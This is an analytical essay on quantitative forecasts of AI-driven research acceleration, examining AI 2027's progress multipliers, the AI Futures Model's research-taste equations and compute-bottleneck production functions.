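Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the superhuman coder's multiplier by listing ways fast, cheap coding would help. A company could concentrate its chips on the most valuable project without leaving them idle while people write code, which they think would speed up research 1.5 to 3 times. Smaller experiments, less wasted computing power and more informative designs each contribute a smaller factor. They reduce the estimate slightly because copies of one AI may share blind spots. The factors multiply to 5.8, which they lower to 5.

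The same method gives a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher. AI 2027 rejects that figure because it seems intuitively too high, and uses two other methods, which give 26 and 24. It acknowledges that the first method's failure at this milestone is also a reason to lower the earlier multiplier of 5.

The estimate of 26 starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast with the same total computing power, and so have a thirtieth as much per hour of work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenfold cut in computing power would reduce their pace to 60% of normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% because they think research at leading companies depends more on computing power. They extrapolate to a thirtyfold cut and get 22%, for a speed-up of about 7. Their stated formula, however, gives 26%, which would raise the speed-up to nearly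 8. This error has much less effect than the change from 60% to 40%, without which the speed-up would be 14.

AI 2027 then multiplies by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. It also applies a reduction of about half, which it calls a wild guess, to account for the loss of diversity.

The estimate of 24 relies on Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked how fast AI would progress if 30 copies of every employee worked 30 times as fast. For the shortest period each person considered, the answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because the question covered all AI progress, and only about half of that comes from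 software. They then multiply by the same 2.5 for researcher quality.

Because only five researchers gave estimates, one answer has a large effect. Leaving out the researcher who expected a twentyfold speed-up lowers the mean to 3.5 and the final estimate from 24 to about 17. Forethought recruited them through its authors' professional networks and warns that they mostly represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Some gave different speed-ups for different lengths of time. One expected three years of progress to take less than four months, a tenfold speed-up, but ten years of progress to take three or four years.

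The close agreement between 24 and 26 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures include the factor of 2.5, which comes from a third survey. That survey also supplies the multiplier for the next milestone.

### Where research taste enters

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people instead of its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the answers. The factor of 2.5 is the square root of 6.25, because a real company already employs a mixture of people and would gain only part of that speedup.

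When the question covered only research taste, the median answer was 3.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this lower number above the human range because they expect better engineering to stop helping much once the supply of chips limits experiments. Better taste would still help because it gets more out of each experiment.

A superintelligent researcher is two of these jumps above the best human, so its multiplier is higher by a factor of 3.25², or about 10, which raises it from 25 to 250. Using the full 6.25 would have given almost 1,000, and a taste gap of 2 would have given only 100. With a gap of 2, the final two steps would take nearly ten months instead of five and a half if the multiplier still rose eightfold in the last step.

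The survey shows that people inside these companies think taste varies a lot, but it does not measure taste itself. The respondents compared two imaginary companies, and nobody checked their answers against real experiments. The forecast also assumes that a given difference in skill is worth as much above the best human as between the median and the best.

For superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate a gap 1.25 times as large as the previous one, which would raise the multiplier about 18-fold. They then use their judgement to reduce the increase to eightfold, which gives a multiplier of 2,000.

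The simulation treats all four multipliers as exact, so the published range of dates reflects only uncertainty about the human-only times. But Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 90% interval of 8 to 139 for the superhuman researcher's multiplier. At the median human-only times, the three steps take about ten months with the central multipliers. If the later multipliers scaled in proportion to the superhuman researcher's, the steps would take about two years with a multiplier of 8 and about four months with 139.

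### The returns hidden in the figures

Kokotajlo and Lifland state an r of about 4 for the period between an AI that matches the median researcher and a superhuman researcher. Research accumulates from 10 to 15 years, or 0.58 doublings. They take the gain in the multiplier to be fivefold, or 2.32 doublings, and 2.32 divided by 0.58 is 4. The same calculation gives an implied r for the later steps:

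| Step | Cumulative research, in years at the 2025 pace | Gain in multiplier | Implied r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher to superhuman researcher | 10 to 15 | 5 times | 4.0 | 0.59 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 15 to 34 | 10 times | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 34 to 114 | 8 times | 1.7 | 0.75 |

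The last row uses the 80 years that the formula gives. With the published median of 95 years, r would be about 1.6. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) revisits the forecast, gives similar values of 2.77 and 1.56, and describes the original estimate of r as crude.

This r is measured in doublings of the progress multiplier, whereas Forethought's is measured in doublings of software, expressed as equivalent copies of an AI. Acceleration still requires r above 1. The multiplier already includes losses from parallel work, so the parallel exponent λ is effectively 1, and each doubling of the multiplier takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

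The implied r falls at each step, but the formula doesn't require this. It drops from 4 to 2.8 because the two steps use different survey answers. The human-only time is based on the assumption that the second gap equals exactly two of the earlier jumps. If each jump still raised the multiplier 5-fold, two would raise it 25-fold and r would stay at 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead use 3.25 per jump, since they now count only taste. Using 3.25 for the first step as well would have given an r of 2.9, with almost no decline afterward.

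Two manual adjustments reduce r from 2.8 to 1.7. The first enlarges the gap from 1.25 to 1.5, which lengthens the human-only time from about 60 years to 80. The second lowers the multiplier by cutting the gain to eightfold, from the 18-fold gain that goes with the original gap.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give contradictory reasons for these adjustments. They enlarge the gap because they expect r to be "increasing" and cut the gain because they expect it to be decreasing. "Increasing" is probably a mistake, since higher returns would shorten the time humans need, and elsewhere they write that r falls as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. They explain in a footnote that they hold r constant in the 19-year calculation because the decline should be small over a short period.

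The formula therefore has no ceiling. In Forethought's model, r reaches zero after a set number of doublings, whereas in AI 2027 r is still well above 1 when the forecast ends, and the calculation doesn't indicate when progress would slow.

The r of 4 also depends on the guess that 10 years of research came before the 5 additional years. With 20 prior years, r would be about 7, and with 5 it would be 2.3. The guess of 5 additional years matters even more. At the slow end of its interval, 25 years, r is 1.3 in the first step and 0.9 in the second, so progress would begin to slow before AI reached superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute their higher r to the greater weight they give to new capabilities (a dispute covered under the starting estimates). But these two guesses about research time could by themselves produce almost any r from below 1 to above 10.

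### How far can taste rise above the human range?

A multiplier of 2,000 requires AI to make about 80 times as much progress as the superhuman researcher does with the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is possible because they estimate that AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at selecting experiments, not counting any advantage in carrying them out. That is equivalent to about six more jumps, each the size of the gap between a median and a top researcher.

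AI 2027 argues from the distribution of human ability. The median researcher at a leading AI company is probably at least 3 times as good as the median AI researcher worldwide, the best are about 3 times better again, and most people could not do the work at all. AI 2027 sees no sign that the gains shrink near the top. It guesses that a vastly larger human population would include someone with about 10 times better research taste, because it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were also at the limit of what is possible. Human brains are also only a small part of the range of possible minds, and AI could differ from them in size, structure and learning method.

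This is a reasonable argument that the limit lies above the best humans, but it gives little reason to put the limit at 1,000 times rather than 20. One of the five researchers Forethought interviewed thought that many people already choose experiments very well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could become. Another suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, which would leave much more to gain from choosing well.

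The post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* challenges the large multipliers by appealing to Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that do not speed up limit how much the whole process can. If AI did not help with 1% of the work, research could go at most 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this limit holds only if researchers keep running the same experiments. If AI chose experiments that were twice as valuable, progress would double even if they took as long to run as before.

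In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the post's author conceded that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding the milestones, since a superhuman researcher by definition has no such weak spots. The author also agreed with a commenter that the remaining disagreement was mostly about the human-only times. The same commenter guessed that the best researchers use computing power 10 times as well as the median researcher, rather than the survey's 3.25 times. That guess would put a superintelligent researcher 100 times above the best human, compared with 10 times under the survey's figure.

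Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that the multiplier must level off somewhere but are very uncertain where. They put little effort into the question because they think their scenario would unfold much the same way even if the multiplier stopped at 1,000. Their best guess is that it goes much higher, and the scenario shows it reaching 1,000,000 by 2035. They suggest reading such numbers loosely, because humans might never make some discoveries that AI could make, and for those the multiplier would be infinite.

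Even this scenario includes a slowdown that the formula does not. In the forecast's last step, the multiplier doubles about every three weeks. If it then takes until 2035 to climb from 2,000 to 1,000,000, each doubling takes nine or ten months on average. If computing power were fixed, a slowdown this large would mean that r had fallen below 1 after superintelligence, but Kokotajlo and Lifland do not say when or why.

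## The AI Futures Model: research taste that rises with capability

AI 2027's forecasters chose a progress multiplier for each milestone partly by judgement. The AI Futures Model, which the same group released in December 2025, calculates the speed-up using equations that tie research taste to the effective compute behind the leading AI. Better software produces AI that chooses better experiments, which improve the software further.

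The simulation has three stages. First, AI takes over all of a company's coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. Its research taste then catches up with the best human researcher's, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher. In the last stage, AI does all the research and keeps improving until it nears the limits of intelligence. The same equations apply throughout, but taste matters more in the later stages, when a shortage of computing power for experiments makes extra coding less and less useful.

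### From effective compute to research taste

The model places AI on the scale of human researchers. Its position, z, is the number of standard deviations by which its taste exceeds that of the median researcher, and z rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of effective compute. An exponential then converts z into a multiplier, T:

> z = constant + slope × log(effective compute)
>
> T = 3.7^(z/3.1)

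Lifland originally estimated that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile makes 3.7 times as much progress per experiment as the median researcher. That percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53. The model applies the same factor above the human range.

| Standard deviations above the median | How rare among human researchers | Taste multiplier, T |
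|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 2.3 |
| 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 13 |
| 9 | 1 in 9 quintillion | 45 |

The last row is close to the model's superintelligent AI researcher. The model uses AI 2027's definition, which places this researcher three times as far above the median as the best human. That is 9.3 standard deviations above the median, with a T of 3.7³, or about 51.

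Modellers quote the slope in standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. Lifland's median estimate was 2.1 until August 2026. Nobody had tracked research taste itself, so the AI Futures Project estimated the slope from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures.

Two more equations complete the loop. Experiment throughput is the rate at which the company can run experiments, given its coding labour and computing power:

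> research effort = T × experiment throughput
>
> growth rate of S = S^(−β) × research effort

While humans still work on the research, the AI's taste replaces that of every researcher with worse taste, and the company's T is the resulting average. With the human distribution above, an AI at the median raises that average by only 12%, while one at the 99.9th percentile raises it 3.4-fold. The feedback is therefore weak until AI approaches the top of the human range.

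### The condition for a taste-only singularity

The AI Futures Project defines a taste-only singularity as progress that keeps accelerating after full automation through better taste alone, without extra computing power or better coding. Let m be the number of times T doubles when effective compute doubles. If training compute is fixed, effective compute is proportional to S, so T is proportional to S^m. With throughput also fixed, the software equation becomes:

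> growth rate of S = constant · S^(−β) · S^m = constant · S^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The parallel exponent λ drops out because this calculation adds no labour.

Lifland's December medians were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, just short of the threshold. Kokotajlo uses a slope of 3 and a top-researcher multiplier of about 4. With Lifland's values for β and the 2025 growth rate of effective compute, those estimates give an m of about 0.375. The table compares both cases with one in which taste never improves.

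| | Taste never improves | Lifland's estimates | Kokotajlo's taste estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | 0.248 | 0.375 |
| β | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| Gain in pace from better taste, per doubling of S | None | 19% | 30% |
| Loss of pace from harder problems, per doubling of S | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Net change in pace | −20% | −5% | +4% |
| Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month | 32 months | 12 months | 8 months |

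All three columns have the same β, but rising capability offsets most of the growing difficulty in Lifland's case and more than offsets it in Kokotajlo's.

The AI Futures Project says that in Lifland's case, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. Each of these doublings requires about four doublings of software. The ratio between successive doubling times is then 2^(β/m − 1), or about 1.2. The project puts the same ratio at roughly 0.7 for AI 2027, and it attributes most of the difference to taste improving more slowly in Lifland's case.

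The slope affects takeoff by changing both the pace of software progress and the amount needed. Going from the best human's research taste to a superintelligent researcher's takes about 15 doublings of software on Lifland's estimates and 11 on Kokotajlo's. If the first doubling takes a month, all 15 take about 22 months and all 11 take about 9.

### What the simulations found

With Lifland's December parameters, 38% of simulations had a taste-only singularity, and 17% had feedback at least as strong as AI 2027's. The median run took about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. The chance of making that transition was 26% within one year and 43% within three years.

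The time between those two milestones is very sensitive to the taste slope. With the other medians unchanged, raising Lifland's slope from 2.1 to about 2.7 would push m above β. Other influential inputs include the gap between median and top researchers and how much a company would slow down if it had less computing power for experiments.

Many simulations without a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence quickly, because the company keeps acquiring chips. More training compute raises taste directly, and the resulting software raises it again. If m is below β and the inputs grow at steady rates, software growth settles toward:

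> software growth = (m × growth of training compute + growth of throughput) / (β − m)

With Lifland's numbers, software would eventually grow 3.7 times as fast as training compute even if experiment throughput did not grow. The 38% figure is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a fast takeoff. A run just below the threshold can look much like one just above it, at least until chip supplies stop growing or research taste nears its limit.

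Lifland adjusted the two takeoff probabilities by hand, to 30% for one year and 60% for three years. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing, and companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo made similar adjustments but trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when coding will be automated. He argued in December that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about individual parameters.

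Fast takeoffs also tend to come early in these simulations. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have stronger feedback than AI 2027, about twice the share in the full set. This is partly because the AI Futures Project assumes that if coding ability improves quickly, research taste probably does too.

### The limit on taste

Without a limit, the exponential would let taste grow forever, so the AI Futures Project caps it, as section 4.2.2 of the model's documentation explains. An exponential remains a good approximation around the human range, but overall growth is slower than exponential and T eventually levels off. The multiplier therefore rises with capability, but the limit brings diminishing returns.

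As T approaches its limit, each doubling of effective compute improves taste less, so m falls toward zero. Because β is constant, m must eventually drop below β, which ends any taste-only singularity.

How soon that happens depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the limit is 1,000 times the median researcher's taste and m starts at 0.375. If T follows a logistic curve against the logarithm of effective compute, m shrinks in proportion to 1 − T/1,000 and falls below β when T is about 160. If m instead shrinks with the share of orders of magnitude remaining, as growth does under GATE's brake, it falls below β when T is only 3, before AI has matched the best human. Neither curve is the project's own formula, and the second is hard to reconcile with near-exponential growth around the human range.

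The project says its limits usually slow the approach to superintelligence only somewhat. The logistic example also has a small effect, reducing m by just 5% at a T of 51.

The ceiling in the AI Futures Model is on research taste, not on software as in GATE and Forethought, so software can keep improving after taste has stopped. With chips and coding fixed, each software doubling would then take 24% longer than the last, as in a plain Jones model with a β of 0.315.

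### The 2026 revisions

The first revision did not change the taste curve. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons they listed all concerned coding, such as faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

In August the project changed the taste parameters after seeing unpublished results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised the slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and the top-researcher multiplier from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead, publishing parameters for the first time, chose a slope of 2.69 and a multiplier of 4.35. With the December values for β and effective compute growth, these give an m of about 0.29 for Lifland and 0.36 for Halstead. Lifland's m therefore stays just below the threshold, while Halstead's, like Kokotajlo's, is above it.

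The August version also simulates the training of each new leading AI. Better algorithms now improve the AI researchers only after a company has trained a model with them, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from an assessment by the evaluator METR that AI was already speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

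In response, they built a simplified model that extends the recent growth of taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation. It predicts a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters. They also ran the full model and discarded every simulation that did not match the estimated speed-up. The median date in the remaining runs is February 2027, partly because AI in those runs typically already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the forecast later, since it implies slower growth.

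Discarding the runs that missed is a sensible way to update the parameters, but it leaves the equations unchanged. If the model went wrong because research taste follows a different curve from the one it assumes, the remaining runs have the same flaw. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

### Can the curve extend beyond human researchers?

A researcher 9 standard deviations above the median would be one in 9 quintillion, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived. No human data can show whether such a researcher would make 45 times as much progress per experiment. After going through the model with its developers, one LessWrong commenter said they had no idea whether the formula holds that far above the median.

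In reply, the AI Futures Project cited a survey of 12 people, which it said to take "with a huge grain of salt". If taste is exponential in standard deviations, each standard deviation should multiply it by the same factor throughout the human range. The project compared the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with that between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if respondents were picturing 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they were picturing 100, close to the 1 that the formula predicts.

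Like AI 2027's survey, this rests on unchecked impressions, so it is weak support even within the human range. It provides no evidence about what happens above the level of the best human.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers extending the scale by rank instead. A million-fold increase in effective compute then moves AI seven orders of magnitude up the rank order in AI research. An AI that starts as a one-in-a-thousand researcher becomes one in 10 billion, or 6.4 standard deviations, which gives a T of about 15 under the December formula. The AI Futures Model's slope of 2.1 would take the same AI to about 11 standard deviations and a T of roughly 110, before any limit on taste. Redwood Research suspects that the rank-order version is too conservative at the top of the human range and beyond, and prefers standard deviations. The two values of T differ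 by a factor of about seven after six orders of magnitude of progress, and no data yet favour either rule.

Experiments have begun to test research taste just above the level of human experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 AI models eight open-ended research problems and had a separate fixed AI agent write all the code, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. The baseline on each problem was the best attempt by at least two human experts. A model counts as having twice the expert's taste if it reaches the same score with half the computing power for experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

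AI research taste can therefore exceed that of good human researchers on fixed problems. But a score of 2.3 converts to a T below 2.3, because doubling the computing power for experiments less than doubles research effort in the AI Futures Model.

The speed of improvement is harder to interpret. At the 2025 pace of progress, a slope of 2.1 implies that taste doubles about every nine months, and Kokotajlo's slope of 3 implies about every six. Sherburn found a doubling time of 14 months up to December 2025 and 3 months since then, which suggests that the AI Futures Model's predicted improvement was too fast before that date and too slow after it. But the AI models' final scores on the same problems doubled every 14.6 months with no change in trend, so the apparent acceleration depends on measuring taste by computing power saved.

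### Skills that are hard to check

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on, a part of taste that is hard to grade and may improve more slowly. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model that splits taste in two. "Transfer" is the share of a small experiment's gain that remains at full scale, which developers can measure and train for. "Validity" is how well the measured gain reflects the research's actual goal, such as a better or more original model.

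If both skills improve by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, the variant predicts that AI will first outperform top human experts at virtually every task in June 2027. If validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, the date moves to February 2029. The 0.5 is assumed rather than measured, but the 20-month delay shows how much the original forecast relies on all parts of taste improving together.

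A model can forecast very powerful AI without relying on superhuman research taste, however. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes one with deliberately conservative assumptions. In most of its simulations, research output still rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. Slower growth in taste would weaken the case for a takeoff lasting months more than the case for dramatic progress within a decade.

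### Who sets the direction, and whether taste goes stale

Averaging taste across the staff gives every researcher equal influence. The commenter who questioned the formula also argued that the top 0.3% of researchers contribute more than their share, because they can set the direction for everyone else. At the extreme, if the best researcher chose every experiment, an AI with equal taste would add nothing, but the averaging rule gives a 3.4-fold gain. The AI Futures Project had planned to try a different rule but ran out of time. The model also leaves out ways human and AI taste might complement each other.

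This objection applies mainly to the years before AI overtakes the best researchers. Once AI makes all the choices, there is no mixture of people to average, so the comparison between m and β is the same under either rule.

Another commenter argues that taste is a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, and that it loses value as the field reaches problems where those rules no longer hold. On this view, reading every textbook would give AI a good start, but it would need a steady supply of new results to keep its judgement current. This objection also applies after full automation. In the model, T depends only on effective compute and never declines.

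On Kokotajlo's taste estimates, m exceeds β by only 0.06, so progress would slow instead of accelerating if each doubling of software made slightly more than 4% of an AI's taste obsolete. Past AI scores on fixed tests would not reveal such a loss, because those tests don't change as the research frontier advances.

The model could also err in the opposite direction. A third commenter pointed out that coding agents already let researchers run more experiments, which should help them develop judgement faster. The model does not link experiment throughput to taste. If experience matters that much, the taste slope would depend on how many experiments a company can run.

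## How fixed experiment compute lowers the returns to added labour

Researchers with better taste learn more from each experiment, but they still need chips to run it. A chip shortage can therefore lower the returns to labour long before software nears a ceiling.

### The constant-elasticity production function

Takeoff modellers usually describe this bottleneck with a formula from economics:

> Y = [(1 − α) · K^ρ + α · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

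K is experiment compute, L is research labour and Y is the research output they produce together. The weight α is labour's share of the contribution to output when both inputs equal 1. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Labour's exponent is the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%:

> labour's exponent = α · L^ρ / [(1 − α) · K^ρ + α · L^ρ]

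If ρ is 0, the elasticity of substitution is 1 and the formula becomes K^(1−α) · L^α, so labour's exponent is always α. Forethought's takeoff model uses this form with α = 0.5, so doubling labour always raises research input by 41%, however few chips each researcher has. As labour outgrows compute, labour's exponent shrinks toward zero if ρ is negative (labour and compute are complements) and rises toward 1 if ρ is positive (they are substitutes).

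The returns parameter for labour alone is λ times labour's exponent, divided by β. It can therefore fall while λ and β stay the same, if labour's exponent falls.

### A thousandfold rise in labour

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson works through an example with equal weights on labour and compute, compute fixed at 1 and ρ = −0.2. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ falls to zero and output approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. The table also shows how r changes from a starting value of 1.2, Forethought's median.

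| Labour, L | Output if ρ = 0 | Output if ρ = −0.2 | Labour's exponent if ρ = −0.2 | r if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 0 | 0 |

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, labour grows in proportion to software, so ten doublings of software raise labour about a thousandfold. Forethought's straight-line rule would lower r only to about 1.06 over that span. If compute is fixed and ρ is −0.2, r falls below 1 once labour has grown 5.4-fold. With Forethought's median λ and β, software growth after the ten doublings is 27% slower than at the start if ρ is −0.2, and 41% faster if ρ is 0.

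Davidson notes that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar output until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude, and concludes that compute is unlikely to block a software intelligence explosion in its early stages. But this compares levels of output, whereas acceleration depends on labour's exponent. With ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold rise in labour leaves output within a factor of about three of the ρ = 0 case but cuts the exponent by more than half.

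The results also depend on the starting point. Davidson gives labour and compute equal weights for today's companies, reasoning that they spend heavily on both top researchers and chips. Forethought's simulation starts later, when AI supplies about 900 times as much labour as today. If ρ is −0.2, labour's exponent has already fallen to 0.20 by then. Progress would start about ten times as fast as today and then slow, unless r would be above about 2.4 if ρ were 0. About 18% of the values in Forethought's range for r are that high, compared with 58% that are above 1.

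### The weight on compute

Fixed compute can also prevent acceleration when ρ is 0, if compute has a large enough weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses continuous annual growth rates at AI companies of about 1.3 for compute (3.7-fold a year), 0.85 for labour (2.3-fold) and 1.1 for software efficiency (3-fold). With a weight of two thirds on compute, total research input grows at 1.15, which gives an r of about 0.96 when both inputs grow together. If only labour grows, the returns are a third of that, or about 0.32, because labour has the remaining third of the weight.

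Spending data give some support for that weight. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that each input's share of research spending can serve as its weight, and they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. In Forethought's model, lowering labour's weight from a half to a third, with λ and β unchanged, would reduce r from 1.2 to 0.8.

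### Why taste escapes the limit in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses the same kind of function to calculate experiment throughput, X, from experiment compute, C, and coding labour, L:

> X = [(1 − α) · (C^0.65)^ρ + α · (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.155

The model raises coding labour to the power of 0.5 to reflect the penalty for parallel work, and compute to the power of 0.65 to reflect diminishing returns to chips. Ten times as much coding labour therefore counts as 3.2 times as much, and ten times as much compute as 4.5 times. If both weights were 0.5 and compute stayed fixed, a thousandfold rise in coding labour would raise throughput only about 4.5-fold, and no amount of extra coding labour could raise it more than about 88-fold. The modellers are very unsure about this limit, and their 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201.

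According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, including experiment compute also delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year compared with AI 2027's timelines model, which counted only labour.

Research taste, T, is not an input to this function. Research effort is taste times throughput, T × X, so doubling taste doubles research effort even if throughput has reached its limit. If throughput could never exceed 32, researchers with ten times the taste would make as much progress as researchers with the old level of taste would at a throughput of 320.

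Where research taste (T) enters the model can determine whether progress accelerates. On Kokotajlo's December estimates, better taste adds 0.375 to the exponent on S, which is enough to outweigh a β of 0.315. If taste instead multiplied labour inside a function that weights labour and compute equally, it would add only about 0.19 at first, and less as effective labour outgrew compute, so progress from taste alone would slow from the start. Davidson's example treats ability this way, since its maximum of 32 applies however clever the AI researchers are.

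Better choices plausibly raise the value of every experiment, which is a good reason to put research taste outside the throughput function. But skilled researchers also replace some experiments with reasoning, which substitutes labour for compute and so belongs inside the function. A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* raised a related doubt in the comments. The modellers estimated the function by asking about human researchers, but a superhuman researcher might find ways to run each experiment with less compute.

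### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They first worked out when software growth would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In the notation used here:

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labour's weight > β |
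| Above 1 | λ > β |

If σ is below 1, acceleration can last only if new ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If the two inputs are easy to substitute, companies should respond by using much more compute per employee, so σ is the slope in this equation:

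> ln(compute / staff) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train leading models. Frontier training runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they could not easily replace these experiments with staff. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

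When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, the standard errors are 0.66 for the compute estimate and 0.42 for the near-frontier experiments estimate. This gives rough 95% intervals of 1.3 to 3.9 for compute and zero to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. Neither interval includes Forethought's value of 1 or the AI Futures Model's value of about 0.87. However, the intervals are unreliable because the data cover only four companies.

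The research compute figures are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, when the second version needs to measure how that number varies. It also means that once the equation controls for training compute, only headcount is left to explain. The ratio is in doubt too, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A different constant ratio would not change the results, but one that varied could.

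Whitfill and Wu prefer neither version outright. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed its result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-wrote with Cunningham and others, describes the findings as inconclusive. The LessWrong post *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* suggests looking beyond this production function and compares it with a Jones-style model.

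### Davidson's case for weaker bottlenecks

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, the debate relied on estimates from other industries, such as Epoch AI's σ of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. The next table shows what different values of ρ imply with equal weights.

| ρ | Maximum speed-up from unlimited labour | Growth in labour at which an r of 1.2 falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
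| −1 | 2 times | 1.4-fold |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 2.3-fold |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 5.4-fold |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 29-fold |
| 0 | No maximum | Never |

Davidson was unsure how Epoch AI had concluded from its figure that an explosion would end before efficiency rose tenfold. The right-hand column shows one possible basis for that conclusion, because at a ρ of −0.4 acceleration ends when labour has little more than doubled.

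In Forethought's research note, Davidson argues that estimates of ρ from other industries, which range from −1.2 to −0.15, overstate the bottleneck. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Finally, they usually cover short periods, whereas over decades economies behave as if ρ were close to 0, perhaps because firms invent production methods that suit whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in the same way within days or weeks.

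The point about extrapolation is sound, but it gives as much reason to doubt a ρ of 0 as a ρ of −0.4. The argument from reorganisation is more speculative, because developing new research methods may itself require experiments.

Davidson relies most on judgements about the maximum speed-up and on the variety of ways to improve AI. With unlimited labour, a company could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, work at smaller scales and optimise all its code. Davidson therefore finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which suggests a ρ between −0.2 and 0. If some kinds of research, such as building better tools around existing models, need few experiments, AI could also concentrate on those.

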